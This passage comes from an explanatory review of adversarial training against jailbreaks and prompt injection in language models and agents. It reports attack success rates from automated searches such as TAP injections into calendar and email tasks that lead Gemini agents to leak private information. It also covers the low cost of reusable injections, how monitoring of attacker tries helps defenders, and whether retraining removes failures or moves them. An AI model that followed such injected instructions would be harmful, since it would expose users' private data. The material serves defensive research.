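Chen and colleagues then ran Petri, an auditing program designed to elicit bad behaviour in conversation. They had used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test, so the Petri results were less affected by that selection. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every type of failure and conversation length. Petri is closer to a real attacker than a list of prompts, but its longest conversations had five turns, a very short search compared with the thousands of queries in the Gemini tests. Chen and colleagues'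 checks for side effects covered mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following but not over-refusal, which could account for some of the improvement on jailbreaks.

### Is it enough to make attacks more expensive?

Neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI claims that training will stop every attack. OpenAI writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compares it to scams. Both companies argue that adversarial training is still worthwhile if it makes attacks take more time and resources.

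Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and asked only whether each defence could be broken, not what resources that would take, so their results don't refute this argument. They say a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in a day, but they also accept that imperfect filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

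Redwood's training doubled the effort needed for a successful attack. Successful attacks on RETA's Qwen agent took a median of 19 rounds of search, against 11 for MetaSecAlign, though few attacks succeeded and a round means something different for each program. For Gemini, the most effective attack didn't take more effort. TAP found its best calendar injection after 4,320 queries to Gemini 2.0 and 2,160 to Gemini 2.5. On the email task, the count fell from 2,700 to 2,160, although the best injection there was also much less effective.

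These costs are low to begin with. The researchers estimate that a highly successful injection against the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to find. The attacker can then reuse it. If it goes to 10,000 people, doubling the cost of the search adds less than a tenth of a cent per person. Raising the cost therefore deters attackers who need a new injection for each victim far more than attackers who can reuse the same one.

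Forcing an attacker to make more tries helps the defender more if someone is monitoring those tries. If a monitoring system has a 2 per cent chance of noticing each try, it will catch an attacker who needs 10 tries about 18 per cent of the time, and one who needs 200 tries about 98 per cent of the time. The developer can then block the account and add the attack to the next round of training. Monitoring doesn't work for models that anyone can download, including the Qwen and Llama defenders in most of the co-training studies, because an attacker can search in private and use only the prompt that works.

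Other safeguards can matter more than the training. In the Gemini calendar test, TAP's ASR was 94.6 per cent against the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5. It was 10.8 per cent against Gemini 2.0 with a warning in its prompt not to reveal private information, and 6.2 per cent against Gemini 2.5 with the same warning. The warning accounted for nearly all of the protection in this test. But it might also stop the agent from sharing information when the user wants it to, and the researchers expect it to be less effective against more complicated attacks.

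How much it helps to make attacks harder also depends on the harm. It is a reasonable goal against spam or petty fraud, where halving the number of successful attacks halves the damage. Ziegler and colleagues were concerned with cases where a single failure would be a catastrophe, and in those cases an extra 24 minutes of searching helps very little.

### Does retraining remove failures or move them?

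Several systems have become harder to attack over successive rounds, including Dinan and colleagues' classifier and MART's chatbot. This could mean that fewer failures remain, or that each round fixes some failures but creates or revives others that the attacker hasn't found yet. To tell which, researchers need to test each version of the defender on attacks aimed at all the others.

Ziegler and colleagues took four classifiers, the original and one from each round of adversarial training, and tested attacks aimed at one on the others. Later classifiers missed fewer of the attacks aimed at earlier ones, so the old failures didn't come back. Attacks aimed at the last classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of the remaining failures had been there from the start.

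This is encouraging, but it covers only three rounds of attack on a small classifier. It also reflects the researchers' choice to train each new classifier on all the attacks collected so far. A developer who keeps updating one model on only the latest attacks has less protection against forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) reports two rounds between an attacker and a chat model and warns that more could cause forgetting. To limit this, its researchers retrained the initial model on all the accumulated data. OpenAI's account of Atlas doesn't mention whether new versions of the agent still resist the old attacks.

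A pilot experiment by He and colleagues looks more like failures moving from one kind of attack to another. They trained Qwen3-4B on fixed attacks plus injections from an attacker that was not rewarded for variety. The attack success rate against the model fell on the kinds of attack used in training but rose from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent on one unseen family. The model also completed only 49.5 per cent of users' tasks when there was no attack, down from 61.9.

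The rise in ASR could be due to chance. It amounts to 21 more failures in 420 cases, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in nine if we treat the two sets of results as independent. Across all five families the researchers count as unseen, the average ASR fell from 33.3 to 19.6 per cent. But the attacker's injections had converged on two templates with the same names as two of those families, so part of this fall may come from the model's familiarity with them. The experiment shows that after retraining, some attacks can succeed as often as before, or slightly more often, even though the average ASR falls.

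Whether repeated retraining eventually makes failures rare depends on how they are distributed. Suppose failures come in groups, and a searcher finds one from the largest group twice an hour and one from each later group half as often as from the group before. The searcher then finds about four failures an hour, or one every 15 minutes. If each round of training removes the largest remaining group, the time between failures doubles every round, to 30 minutes, then an hour, then two. Now suppose the same four failures an hour come equally from 100 groups. Removing one group then lengthens the 15 minutes by only nine seconds. Redwood's three rounds together doubled the time between failures, which lies between these extremes, and nobody has published a long enough series of rounds to show which extreme real chat models resemble.

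There is also no agreed way to tell when adversarial training has made a model robust enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, cites the security researcher Nicholas Carlini on this point. Finding text that breaks a model is a hard search problem, so a failed search doesn't prove that no such text exists.
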